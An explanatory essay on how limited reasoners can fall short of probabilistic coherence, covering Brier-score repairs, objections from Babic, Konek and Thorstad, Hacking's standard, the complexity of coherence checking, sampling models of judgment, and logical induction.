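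So the theorem doesn't show that a less incoherent agent is generally more accurate. A weaker connection between incoherence and inaccuracy holds for every comparison. On the Brier score, an agent's degree of incoherence equals the largest improvement it could guarantee by changing its credences. For 0.6/0.6, that improvement is 0.02, achieved by moving to 0.5/0.5. No other move can guarantee more, because the equally weighted average improvement over the two cases is 0.02 minus the squared distance between the new credences and 0.5/0.5.

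A less incoherent agent therefore misses out on less guaranteed accuracy. Someone who thinks this makes the agent more rational can compare it to turning down money. A person who turns down a sure extra $90 seems to choose worse than one who turns down a sure extra $1, even if the first happens to end up richer. The comparison is somewhat persuasive about the two people's choices, but it gives a user little reason to trust the less incoherent agent's answers. An agent that assigns 0.95 to a claim and 0.05 to its negation misses out on no guaranteed accuracy and may still be badly wrong.

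### Does luck decide who is more coherent?

Moving to 0.55/0.55 improves accuracy whether A is true or false, so the gain doesn't depend on luck. Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* raises a different problem, with using incoherence to rank agents. Babic finds the betting argument for approximate coherence compelling but argues that one coin toss can reverse the ranking.

Suppose Ann and Ben are each unsure of a coin's chance of landing tails, θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Each has a credence density, a curve whose area over any range gives the credence that θ lies there. A coherent density has a total area of 1. Ann's density, 1/(1 − θ), has infinite area, while Ben's, 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), has area π, so Ben is closer to coherence.

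They toss the coin once and multiply their densities by the chance of the result they saw. After tails, Ann's area is still infinite and Ben's is π/2, so Ben is still closer to coherence. After heads, Ann's density becomes a flat line with an area of 1, which makes her perfectly coherent, while Ben's area is again π/2. Both have responded to the evidence in the same way, and Babic thinks a judgement of their rationality should not depend on how the coin landed.

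Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences on new evidence, normally ends by dividing the new density by its total area, which brings the area back to 1. Babic omits this step in the example because it would remove the incoherence that De Bona and Staffel want to measure. But without it, even a coherent agent becomes incoherent, since a flat density has area 1 before the toss and area 1/2 after tails. Ann's infinite area is also impossible for an agent with credences between 0 and 1 in a finite list of claims.

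A milder version of the problem arises without either feature. Suppose one agent's credences conditional on heads are badly incoherent but its credences conditional on tails are coherent, while another agent is slightly incoherent in both cases. If each agent adopts the matching conditional credences after the toss, which of them is closer to coherence depends on how the coin lands. Staffel's view can allow this if its rankings apply only to an agent's credences at one time. Babic replies that an agent's present credences already commit it to particular credences after heads and after tails, so the conflict exists before the toss. This is a good reason not to treat a single incoherence score as a lasting measure of a reasoner's rationality, but it does not undermine the case for a particular repair.

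### What can an agent do if it cannot find the route?

A proof that there is a good way to become more coherent may not help an agent that lacks the logical knowledge or the time to find the nearest coherent credences.

Staffel replies that the theory is meant for evaluating thinkers, not advising them. In a passage Jackson quotes, Staffel writes that the theory cannot settle "how particular irrational thinkers should reason or change their credences". Advice would depend partly on psychology, and on whether the effort would be better used elsewhere. Jackson finds this disappointing in a theory meant for imperfect thinkers. Moral philosophers look for principles that guide action without having to study how to teach children morality, and Jackson thinks philosophers of credence could do something similar.

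Staffel also uses the distinction between evaluation and advice to answer the problem of logical omniscience. Of the two logic students, the one who gave the tautology a credence of 1 has the credence that the evidence supports but formed it badly. The student who gave it 0.5 formed that credence sensibly, though the evidence supports 1. Jackson objects that this assumes everyone's evidence fully supports every tautology, including those that a person could never work out.

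In *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, Daoust questions whether it always makes sense to compare a reasoner with an ideal thinker. A fair comparison requires an ideal thinker with the same information, and sometimes no such thinker is possible. For instance, a person may know that they often make mistakes in arithmetic, but a flawless reasoner could not know this about itself.

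These objections show that the theory is an incomplete guide, but the geometry behind it is more helpful than Staffel claims. An agent that notices only that its credences in A and not-A are both 0.6 can move both to 0.5 and leave its other credences alone. Its total Brier penalty then falls by 0.02 whichever claims are true, because the penalties for its other credences stay the same. The squared distance between its credences and full coherence also falls by at least 0.02.

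The agent doesn't need to be logically omniscient. If it mistakenly treats some impossible cases as possible, the set of credences it counts as coherent is too large but still contains all the truly coherent ones. Moving to the nearest point in this larger set improves the Brier score in every case the agent treats as possible, including the actual one. The guarantee fails if the agent rules out the actual case. A limited reasoner can therefore benefit from repairing the inconsistencies it understands, provided that it is cautious about what it rules out and the repair takes little computation.

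### When coherence conflicts with other norms

Besides coherence, rationality may require credences to match known chances, and the nearest coherent credences may not match them, as the trick coin example showed. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, uses a similar case to work out what the agent should do instead. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but he has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. Moving both credences to 0.5 would improve his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands.

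Moving to 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails is riskier, since Joshua's score would rise to 1.28 if the coin landed heads. But it would fall to 0.08 if the coin landed tails, which is four times as likely. His expected score is 0.32, much better than the guaranteed 0.50. Joshua should give up the guarantee because he knows that the coin favors tails, and the guaranteed score doesn't take that into account.

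The nearest coherent credences can also lead to worse decisions. Konek offers Joshua a choice between two options:

- a cautious one worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails
- a bold one worth −1 if the coin lands heads and 6 if it lands tails

Given the known chances, the bold option has an expected value of 4.6 and the cautious one 3.8. If Joshua relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he chooses the bold option. If he raises that credence to 0.5, he switches to the cautious option and his expected value falls by 0.8, even though bettors can no longer exploit him. Konek concludes that immunity to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action.

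Konek's remedy is to score credences by how far the choices they recommend fall short of the best ones, averaged over the decisions an agent might face. This produces another proper score. For a single claim and its negation, Konek proves that some step towards coherence improves both accuracy and guidance if the scores used to measure them are similar enough, as the Brier and logarithmic scores are. But if accuracy is measured by the spherical score, another proper score, and guidance by the logarithmic score, no step towards coherence from credences of 0.9 in the claim and 0.2 in its negation is certain to improve both. Konek doesn't fully defend the assumption that the scores will be similar, and leaves larger sets of claims to future work.

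*Unsettled Thoughts* considers two ways to handle several norms at once. The piecemeal strategy measures how far an agent falls short of each norm and then combines the results. The bundle strategy measures the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy all the norms together. According to Jackson, Staffel thinks the bundle strategy has significant advantages. For Joshua, only credences of 0.2 and 0.8 are both coherent and faithful to the known chances. The squared distance to that pair is 0.36 from his original credences and 0.18 from 0.5/0.5, so moving to 0.5/0.5 takes him halfway by this measure. That result is sensible, but an agent that doesn't know what its evidence supports can't use the bundle strategy to choose a repair.

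Even a reasoner that knows every norm may not do best by imitating an ideal one. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, shows that imperfect agents do not always get the best results they could when they form new credences by the rules that suit ideal agents. Economists study a similar problem in the theory of the second best, where removing one flaw from a system can make it worse if another flaw is unavoidable. For example, if two errors in a forecast cancel out, correcting only one makes the forecast less accurate. *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* (2024) argues that an incoherent combination of attitudes can be the best option available to an imperfect thinker, and David Thorstad argues that limited agents may have to trade coherence against accuracy.

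## The view that incoherent credences can be rational under limits

An agent with limited time usually chooses a way of thinking, and its credences follow from that, rather than choosing each credence separately. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, David Thorstad argues that the ways of thinking that produce the most accurate judgments often don't produce the most coherent ones. If he is right, an agent that sensibly aims at accuracy may end up with incoherent credences without having made a mistake. Thorstad doesn't think the two goals always conflict, so he has to explain when and why they do.

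### How a better method can be less coherent

Psychologists have studied a rule of thumb called "take the best", which an agent can use to judge which of two cities is larger. The agent ranks clues, such as whether a city is a national capital or has an airport, by reliability. It goes down the list until a clue favours one city, and judges that city to be larger. The rule is quick and often accurate, but a single clue near the top outweighs everything below it. One natural improvement is to keep going until one city leads by two clues.

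The improved rule can go round in circles. In Thorstad's example, a higher number means that the clue points to a larger city.

| Clue, most reliable first | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the agent compares A and B, the first clue is a tie, the second favors B and the other three favor A, so the agent judges A larger. When it compares B and C, the first clue favors C and the next three favor B, so it judges B larger. When it compares A and C, the first two clues favor C, and the agent stops there and judges C larger. These three judgments form a circle, which the original rule can never produce.

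These are yes-or-no judgments, but the same problem arises for credences. At most two of the three judgments can be true, so coherent credences in them add up to no more than 2. An agent that is 80% confident in each has credences that add up to 2.4. It could fix this by lowering each credence to two thirds, but only after noticing the circle. With 100 cities, there are 161,700 sets of three to check.

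Thorstad gives indirect evidence that the improved rule is more accurate, but does not measure its accuracy. As the required lead grows, the rule turns into a simple count of the clues on each side, which in many settings predicts about as well as statistical regression. The example therefore shows that a plausible improvement can create incoherence, but not how often this happens or how much accuracy the improvement adds.

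Thorstad traces the conflict to two sources. One is that good thinkers use several rules of thumb, because none works well everywhere, and different rules can give different answers to the same question. Suppose two people each shop every week for an aunt who likes both muesli and granola. The first looks only at quality and always picks the muesli. The second thinks hard on the first trip, relies on memory for months, and then thinks hard again, by which time the muesli has become smaller and more expensive. The second shopper now switches to granola, although nothing has changed since the previous week, when they judged that the aunt would prefer muesli. The first shopper stays consistent but keeps buying muesli every week after it has become the wrong choice.

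The other source of incoherence is complexity. A sophisticated thinker has too much information to use all of it every time, so it uses different parts on different occasions. Thorstad notes that researchers have documented incoherence in humans more often than in other animals, and have no credible evidence of it in plants. This is weak evidence that complexity causes incoherence, since scientists can test for many more kinds of incoherence in people than in plants.

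The shopper's two judgments are also a week apart, and the probability axioms only constrain credences held at the same time. Thorstad replies that the shopper changed judgments without new evidence or a change in the aunt's tastes. That makes the change odd, but a shopper who drops the old judgment on reaching the new one can be coherent throughout. The city example is stronger because an agent could hold all three judgments at once.

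Thorstad accepts the theorems showing that an incoherent agent can become more accurate by moving towards the nearest coherent credences. He replies that the theorems compare finished sets of credences without accounting for the thinking needed to produce them. Changing how an agent thinks to make its credences more coherent can reduce accuracy by more than the added coherence improves it. But he has no general objection to an agent that picks a strategy for its accuracy and then tries to apply it coherently, as long as coherence does not take complete priority.

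### A standard that allows for ignorance of logic

The philosopher Ian Hacking challenged the demand for logical omniscience in 1967. Under the betting argument, an agent is open to criticism if it accepts bets that lose money in every possible case, so the verdict depends on which cases count as possible. Hacking proposed counting every case that the agent has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. A case with a hidden contradiction can still count, because an agent that hasn't found the contradiction cannot see that its bets are bound to lose. The accuracy argument can be modified in the same way.

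Suppose a beginner in logic has a credence of 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.2 in the formula "not (not-A and not-B)", without having worked out what the formula means. As far as the beginner knows, all eight combinations of true and false are possible. No set of bets the beginner would consider fair loses money in every combination, and no other set of credences is more accurate in every combination. Once the beginner realises that the formula is true exactly when A or B is true, only four combinations remain possible, and the credence in the formula must be between 0.5 and 0.8. If the beginner also learns that A and B cannot both be true, it must be 0.8. The standard becomes stricter as the agent learns more, and for an agent that knows all of logic it is the same as the probability axioms.

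By this standard, the mathematician who gave the Riemann hypothesis a credence of 95% in 2025 did nothing wrong, because nobody had ruled out the cases in which it was false.

One worry is that this rewards laziness, since an agent that never reasons never rules anything out. Hacking's answer relied on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that an agent that uses information properly can expect to decide at least as well with it as without it, if getting it takes no time or effort. Thinking does take time and effort, but the same calculation shows that it is worthwhile when the expected gain outweighs them.

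The calculation can also be done in terms of accuracy. A student with a credence of 0.5 in an unfamiliar formula expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the formula has two variables, a truth table with four rows will settle whether it is a tautology and remove the penalty, so a student who cares about the answer has little excuse not to draw one. The mathematician expected a penalty of only 0.0475 (0.95 × 0.05), and in 2025 nobody knew of any amount of effort that would be enough to remove it.

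Estimating what a piece of reasoning will be worth takes reasoning too, so at some point the agent has to stop estimating and act on habit or a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal, in which an event counts as "apparently possible" until the agent has determined that it conflicts with its information, and calls the difficulty of avoiding paradox in this area formidable. It also describes Good's trick for keeping the agent coherent, in which the agent imagines an accomplice who knows whether the hypothesis is true. The agent then treats its own uncertainty as uncertainty about what the accomplice knows, which, as the encyclopedia points out, changes what the uncertainty is about.

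Under Hacking's standard, incoherence is excusable only when it comes from not knowing the logic. Credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A don't qualify, since anyone who understands the word "not" already knows that both can't be true. Defending an agent with those credences requires arguing that correcting them would take too much time or computation.

### What it costs to check coherence

Computer scientists use the class NP to describe how hard it is to check credences for coherence. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, since a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

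The best-known example is 3-SAT. It starts with a list of conditions such as "x or y or not-z", each containing three variables or their negations, and asks whether any choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Checking whether credences in logically complex claims are coherent is NP-complete as well, and the proof is short:

1. Checking coherence is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Take any list of 3-SAT conditions and imagine an agent with a credence of 1 in each. A probability distribution can produce these credences only by putting all its weight on cases in which every condition is true. The credences are therefore coherent exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the whole list, so anyone who could check coherence quickly could solve 3-SAT quickly.
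2. Checking coherence is in NP. Coherent credences are a weighted average of the possible cases, and by a theorem of geometry, an average of this kind for k claims never needs more than k + 1 cases. Those cases and their weights make up a short proof of coherence, which a computer can check with simple arithmetic.

Texts written before October 2026 often go further and treat problems like this as needing exponential time. They rely on the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999 and which is now known to be false. According to the hypothesis, for some constant c > 0, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case.

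OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26, 2026, with a proof in Lean. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog *Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that the new method runs in roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) time, up to a constant factor in the exponent. An internal Claude model had found a similar method on October 16 with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

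The exponent now grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the constant factor is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, a problem with a million variables has an exponent of about 967,000 instead of 1,000,000. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method will ever beat the technique that working 3-SAT programs already use.

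The faster method also doesn't automatically apply to coherence. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The most direct translation of a coherence check also adds too many, because with k credences it has to describe up to k + 1 cases at once, each with its own copy of every variable.

The larger question of whether every problem in NP has a fast solution, known as P versus NP, is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow believes the answer is no and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He adds that even a proof might change little in practice. A method that is fast in the mathematical sense could still be too slow to use, and if no fast method exists, current programs may still handle the problems people care about.

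Nobody knows a fast method for checking coherence that works for every set of credences, so a limited reasoner will probably miss some incoherence in any large and logically complicated set. This does not excuse the 0.6/0.6 agent, which needs only one addition to find its mistake.

An agent can avoid having to check its credences for coherence by storing them in a form that is always coherent. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* gives an example with three claims: it is warm, the window is open, and there are people on the street. A full set of credences about them takes seven numbers. If the window and the people are independent given whether it is warm, five numbers are enough, and any five numbers between 0 and 1 give a coherent result. The reduction grows quickly with more claims, but according to the chapter, the calculations are often still too slow even with much stronger simplifications.

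This shortcut reduces accuracy when the simplifying assumption is false. Suppose two claims each have a probability of 0.5 and are always either both true or both false. An agent that treats them as independent gives their conjunction a credence of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Its credences are coherent, but its credence in the conjunction has a squared error of 0.0625. An agent that remembered ten random past occasions and used the fraction in which both claims were true would have an expected squared error of only 0.025, even though its credences in related claims might be incoherent.

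### Incoherence as a by-product of sampling

Some psychologists think that people estimate probabilities by sampling. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater develop this idea in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020). On their account, the brain recalls or imagines examples because it can't look up a probability directly. Someone who wonders how likely it is to rain tomorrow brings to mind a few similar days and notes how many were wet. The person's estimates would approach a coherent set of probabilities if they drew many samples, but with only a few, chance makes the estimates inconsistent with one another.

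Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.3, and an agent draws ten independent samples each time someone asks it a question. Its answer is the fraction of samples in which it rains. The expected squared error of this answer is the variance of the fraction, 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10 = 0.021. An agent that says 0.5 to everything gives 0.5 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, which is coherent, but its squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, nearly twice as large.

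To estimate the probability that it will stay dry, the sampler draws ten new samples. Its two answers add up to 1 on average, but the sum has a variance of 0.042, so it typically misses 1 by about 0.2. The sum is exactly 1 only about 19% of the time. If the probability of rain with wind is 0.25, the sampler will also rate rain with wind as more likely than rain in about 31% of cases. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and many people make it.

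Which agent is more accurate depends on the true probability and the number of samples. If the true probability is between about 0.35 and 0.65, the agent that always says 0.5 is more accurate than the ten-sample agent. With five samples, the sampling agent is less accurate even at 0.3. But if all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, the ten-sample agent's average squared error is about 0.017, against 0.083 for the agent that always says 0.5, so an agent that faces many different questions does much better by sampling, despite the incoherence.

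Zhu, Sanborn and Chater add a correction for small samples, because ten wet samples out of ten don't justify certainty about rain. If S of N samples are wet, the agent answers (S + β)/(N + 2β), where a positive β pulls the answer towards 0.5. In the rain example, setting β to 1 lowers the expected squared error from 0.021 to about 0.016, but the sum of the two answers still differs from 1 by about 0.17.

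The correction also creates a systematic bias when there are more than two possibilities. If three outcomes each have a probability of one third, the average answer for each is 0.36, so the three answers total about 1.08 on average. People's estimates do tend to add up to more than 1 when they judge several exclusive possibilities separately.

The bias cancels out in other combinations of questions. For any two claims A and B, adding the estimates for A and for B, then subtracting those for "A and B" and for "A or B", should give zero on average. The cognitive scientist Fintan Costello and the mathematical physicist Paul Watts tested this combination in 2014 and found averages close to zero, even though the individual estimates were often incoherent. Coherent probabilities blurred by noise would produce this result, though Costello and Watts explain the noise differently, as errors in reading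 from memory.

The same arithmetic applies to measuring a language model's credence by asking a question ten times and counting the answers. Even if the model's underlying frequencies for rain and dry weather were 0.3 and 0.7, the sum of the measured frequencies would typically differ from 1 by about 0.2.

### What a cheap repair is worth

The sampler was more accurate than one coherent rival, but that rival was a weak baseline. A better comparison is with the same sampler after its answers have been adjusted to be coherent.

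Suppose the sampler gives 0.4 to rain and 0.8 to dry weather. The second answer implies 0.2 for rain, so the sampler can average 0.4 and 0.2 and give 0.3 to rain and 0.7 to dry weather, the nearest coherent pair by the Brier score. Because the two answers come from separate samples, this small calculation also halves the expected squared error, from 0.021 to 0.0105.

The improvement comes from combining information. If the sampler had used its first ten samples for both questions, its answers of 0.4 and 0.6 would have been coherent, but its expected error would still have been 0.021. The mismatch between 0.4 and 0.8 was useful because it showed that the sampler had two separate pieces of evidence about the same thing and was using only one at a time.

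Without the repair, the agent would need twenty samples per question instead of ten to reach an error of 0.0105. The repair is therefore worthwhile if it takes less effort than drawing ten more samples per question, as it obviously does for rain and dry weather. If finding the connection between two claims takes a long proof, the agent should probably draw the extra samples and leave the mismatch alone. Someone who answers the two questions months apart, and remembers neither the samples nor the first answer, cannot make the repair.

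Thorstad asks how coherence should be weighed against accuracy when they conflict. Anyone who always puts coherence first has to explain why an agent should prefer it to being right. If trade-offs are allowed, we have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in coherence. The sampling case doesn't require that decision, because coherence doesn't have to count for anything on its own. The agent repairs a mismatch whenever the gain in accuracy makes the repair the best use of its effort. This defence of incoherence covers only agents that have already made the repairs that take little effort.

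### Do incoherent people do worse?

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed research on people who break various rules of coherent judgment and choice, and found little evidence that doing so harms them. If incoherence were a serious handicap, we would expect incoherent people to have worse lives, or at least worse beliefs.

Nathan Berg, Guido Biele and Gigerenzer surveyed economists at the American Economic Association's 2006 meeting about a screening test for prostate cancer, and checked whether their probabilities fitted together as Bayes' rule requires. Those with inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average, while those with consistent beliefs were substantially less accurate. This could happen because two roughly correct figures picked up from different places may not quite fit together, whereas someone who works out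 one figure from a false one will be consistent but wrong about both.

Other research suggests that people correct their incoherence when it loses them money. In a 1990 experiment by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, a trader repeatedly exploited people whose choices contradicted the prices they had set, and the contradictions disappeared after a few rounds. So if incoherence rarely loses people money in ordinary life, the reason may be that they fix the cases that would and leave the others.

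Correcting people's incoherent probabilities can still make them more accurate. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami had intelligence analysts judge the probabilities of competing hypotheses. They report that adjusting each analyst's numbers to add up properly, and then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%, though part of that gain came from the averaging.

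These findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The survey compared different people, and the more consistent ones did not know more. The study of analysts compared the same people's judgments before and after their inconsistencies were repaired. The ten-sample agent fits both findings, since it is more accurate than a coherent agent that always says 0.5 but less accurate than it would be after reconciling its own answers. Most of the research that Arkes and colleagues reviewed concerned choices and preferences rather than probabilities, so their review is weaker evidence about credences than its title might suggest.

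### When incoherence is rational

A limited reasoner can rationally keep incoherent credences when all of these conditions hold:

- Its method is a good one for the effort. No coherent method that it could use at the same cost would be expected to give more accurate answers over the range of questions it faces.
- It has not noticed the conflict, or it knows of the conflict but cannot repair it cheaply. Two credences in A and not-A that are both in front of the agent fail this condition.
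- Searching for hidden conflicts, or repairing a known one, would improve its accuracy less than spending the same effort on more evidence or more samples.
- No important decision depends on the conflicting credences together. When one does, the possible loss goes up and a more expensive check may be worth paying for.

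## The view that limited reasoners need only resist limited exploiters

In 2025, anyone who had secretly proved the Riemann hypothesis could have bought tickets on it from the mathematician at 95 cents each, for a certain gain of 5 cents per ticket. As far as anyone knows, no such bettor existed, so the mathematician was in no danger. This suggests a third standard for limited reasoners, under which an agent is rational enough if no bettor with comparable limits can exploit it.

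The standard resembles Hacking's, under which an agent may treat a case as possible until it has ruled the case out, but it can be more demanding. For example, under Hacking's standard, an agent that has not calculated a very distant digit of π may give any credence, even 0.99, to the claim that the digit is a 7. But if the agent did this for thousands of such digits, a bettor who can't calculate them either, and knows only that about one in ten is a 7, would expect to profit by betting against it.

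### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical theory in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine an agent that sets a price for every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises its prices every day. The agent buys and sells $1 tickets on each sentence at these prices, which serve as its credences. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process, such as mathematicians submitting computer-checked proofs to a database, publishes a growing list of theorems.

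The agent's opponents are traders, which are computer programs that read all the prices so far and output a list of tickets to buy and sell. A trader's running time on day n can grow only polynomially, for instance in proportion to n², so it can run longer each day but can't search through exponentially many possibilities.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's cash and tickets in every case that the published theorems leave open. A trader exploits the agent if the total value of these holdings never falls below some fixed amount in any open case, but rises without limit in at least some of them. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the theorem is published on day 100, the trader has risked $50 by then, and it gains 50 cents a day forever after.

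An agent that no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be one by describing how it could set its prices each day:

1. List all the traders. A computer can do this by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that runs over.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any trade that could lose more than the budget in a case that is still open.
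3. Combine the traders into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list so that the total risk stays finite.
4. Find prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing that day, whatever the truth turns out to be.

If any single trader could exploit these prices, the combined trader could too. It can't, so none of them can.

Finding the prices in the last step is difficult because they depend on the trades, which depend on the prices. For example, the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so buyers profit, and false at 50 cents or more, so sellers profit. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and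 sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

### How resisting traders leads to coherence

A logical inductor's credence in any sentence must converge to a limit. If it instead kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, for example, a trader could buy a ticket at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

These limits must also be coherent with one another. Suppose the published theorems show that A and B can't both be true, and the agent's prices settle at 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". Every day from then on, a trader can sell a ticket on "A or B", buy one on A and one on B, and gain 10 cents in every open case.

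The agent gets some of these benefits before it can prove the claims involved. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. The sum of the agent's credences on day n in the three possible outputs for input n approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would take far longer than n days. Similarly, if distant digits of π are hard to predict, the agent learns to assign a credence of about 0.1 to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

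### What logical induction does not promise

All these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore give every sentence a credence of 0 for the first trillion days. So no finite record of an agent's credences can show whether the agent meets the standard, and that makes the standard useless for testing a real AI system.

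There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a computer could calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below 1, a day after which the agent's credence in the theorem stays above the threshold. The computer could then determine whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while tracking the agent's credence. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, the credence settles below 1, so the computer eventually finds it below a threshold whose day has passed. But no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem of a theory rich enough to describe computer programs, so no computer can calculate those days.

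Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and there is no obvious way to make it focus on a question someone cares about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives neither an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do nor a useful estimate of how much computation a given task requires.

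### Bets that nobody ever settles

The original betting argument assumes that every bet is eventually settled. A bet on a mathematical conjecture may never be settled, because the conjecture can remain open forever.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 that P equals NP and 0.3 that it doesn't. A bettor can buy a ticket on each answer from the agent for 60 cents in total, and will collect $1 if someone settles the question. If nobody ever does, the bettor loses the 60 cents, so the profit isn't guaranteed. If both credences are 0.6, the agent is still exploitable, because a bettor who sells it both tickets for $1.20 will never pay out more than $1.

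In general, if A and B can't both be true, the argument supports only this rule:

credence in "A or B" ≥ credence in A + credence in B.

An agent that breaks the rule loses to a bettor who buys a ticket on "A or B" and sells tickets on A and on B. Any proof of A also proves "A or B", as does any proof of B, so the bettor's winnings always cover the payout. If the credence in "A or B" is higher than the sum, the bettor has to make the opposite trades. If someone then proves "A or B" without showing which is true, the bettor owes $1 and collects nothing.

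Coherent credences satisfy this weaker rule too, so the problem doesn't count against coherence. It only allows an agent to be incoherent in one direction. The philosopher Brian Weatherson keeps the usual addition rule but replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not-A" is not a logical truth. If A is an open question, an agent could then give 0.3 to A, 0.3 to not-A, and 0.6 to "A or not-A".

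Logical inductors end up fully coherent because of how Garrabrant and colleagues count profits. In one of their examples, "A or B" can be proved, but neither A nor B can be proved alone. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, for $5. At least one of the two is true in every case that hasn't been ruled out, so the tickets are worth at least $10 on paper, even though none will ever pay out. A betting exchange could make the gain real by offering $1 for each pair of tickets. But an agent that expects to be paid only for proofs has no reason to accept that rule, so this part of the case for coherence depends on how bets settle.

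### Avoiding sure losses without coherent credences

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. In each round their agent chooses one of several options, estimates the reward and then receives it. It can consult a large set of hypotheses, which are simple programs that each recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

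- Its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure payment of x dollars or a ticket that pays $1 if some distant binary digit of π is 1. The value of x varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and predicts x. It is never wrong, so the agent can estimate less than x only finitely many times. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and predicts 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, so it must eventually estimate at least 0.49 too. The same argument applies to 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

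Because the agent can't keep overestimating, it must actually earn the better of x and 0.5 on average, which requires almost always taking the ticket when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above it. A hypothesis that predicts 0.9 from the ticket does no harm, because the ticket pays about 0.4 less than predicted per test, on average, and the agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis.

The agent also learns to avoid Dutch books. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some easily identified option guarantees at least a certain reward in each round, the agent's average reward will eventually at least match the average guarantee. Refusing a bet is usually such an option. As with logical induction, this holds only in the long run, so the agent may bet foolishly at first.

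This agent estimates rewards but does not need credences in A, not-A or "A or B". An agent can therefore learn to avoid sure losses without being coherent, which weakens the betting argument as a reason to train a model for coherence itself. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would imply coherence.

### Bettors who can trade only a few claims

Daniel Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* limits how many claims a bettor can combine, rather than the bettor's computing time. This version applies to an agent's current credences, so researchers can test it on a real model. A bettor at level k may trade up to k claims at once, and a known rule of logic must connect them. For example, a bettor at level 2 can trade a claim and its negation, and a bettor at level 3 can trade "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is taller than C".

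The largest profit that a level-k bettor can guarantee per unit staked is

maxₛ d(pₛ, Cₛ),

where S ranges over the permitted groups of at most k claims, pₛ is the agent's credences in that group, Cₛ is the set of coherent credences for the group on its own, and d is the largest single change needed to reach that set. This follows from the earlier result that arbitrage profit equals distance from coherence, applied to one group at a time. An agent is therefore safe from level-k bettors exactly when its credences in every permitted group are coherent by themselves. This property is known as local consistency. Raising k can only help the bettor, and when k equals the total number of claims, safety requires full coherence.

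Checking full coherence is NP-complete, but for any fixed k, the work of checking every group of k claims grows only polynomially with the total number of claims. A thousand claims contain about 166 million groups of three, each with at most eight combinations of true and false to consider. They contain about 41 billion groups of four, so the work rises quickly with k.

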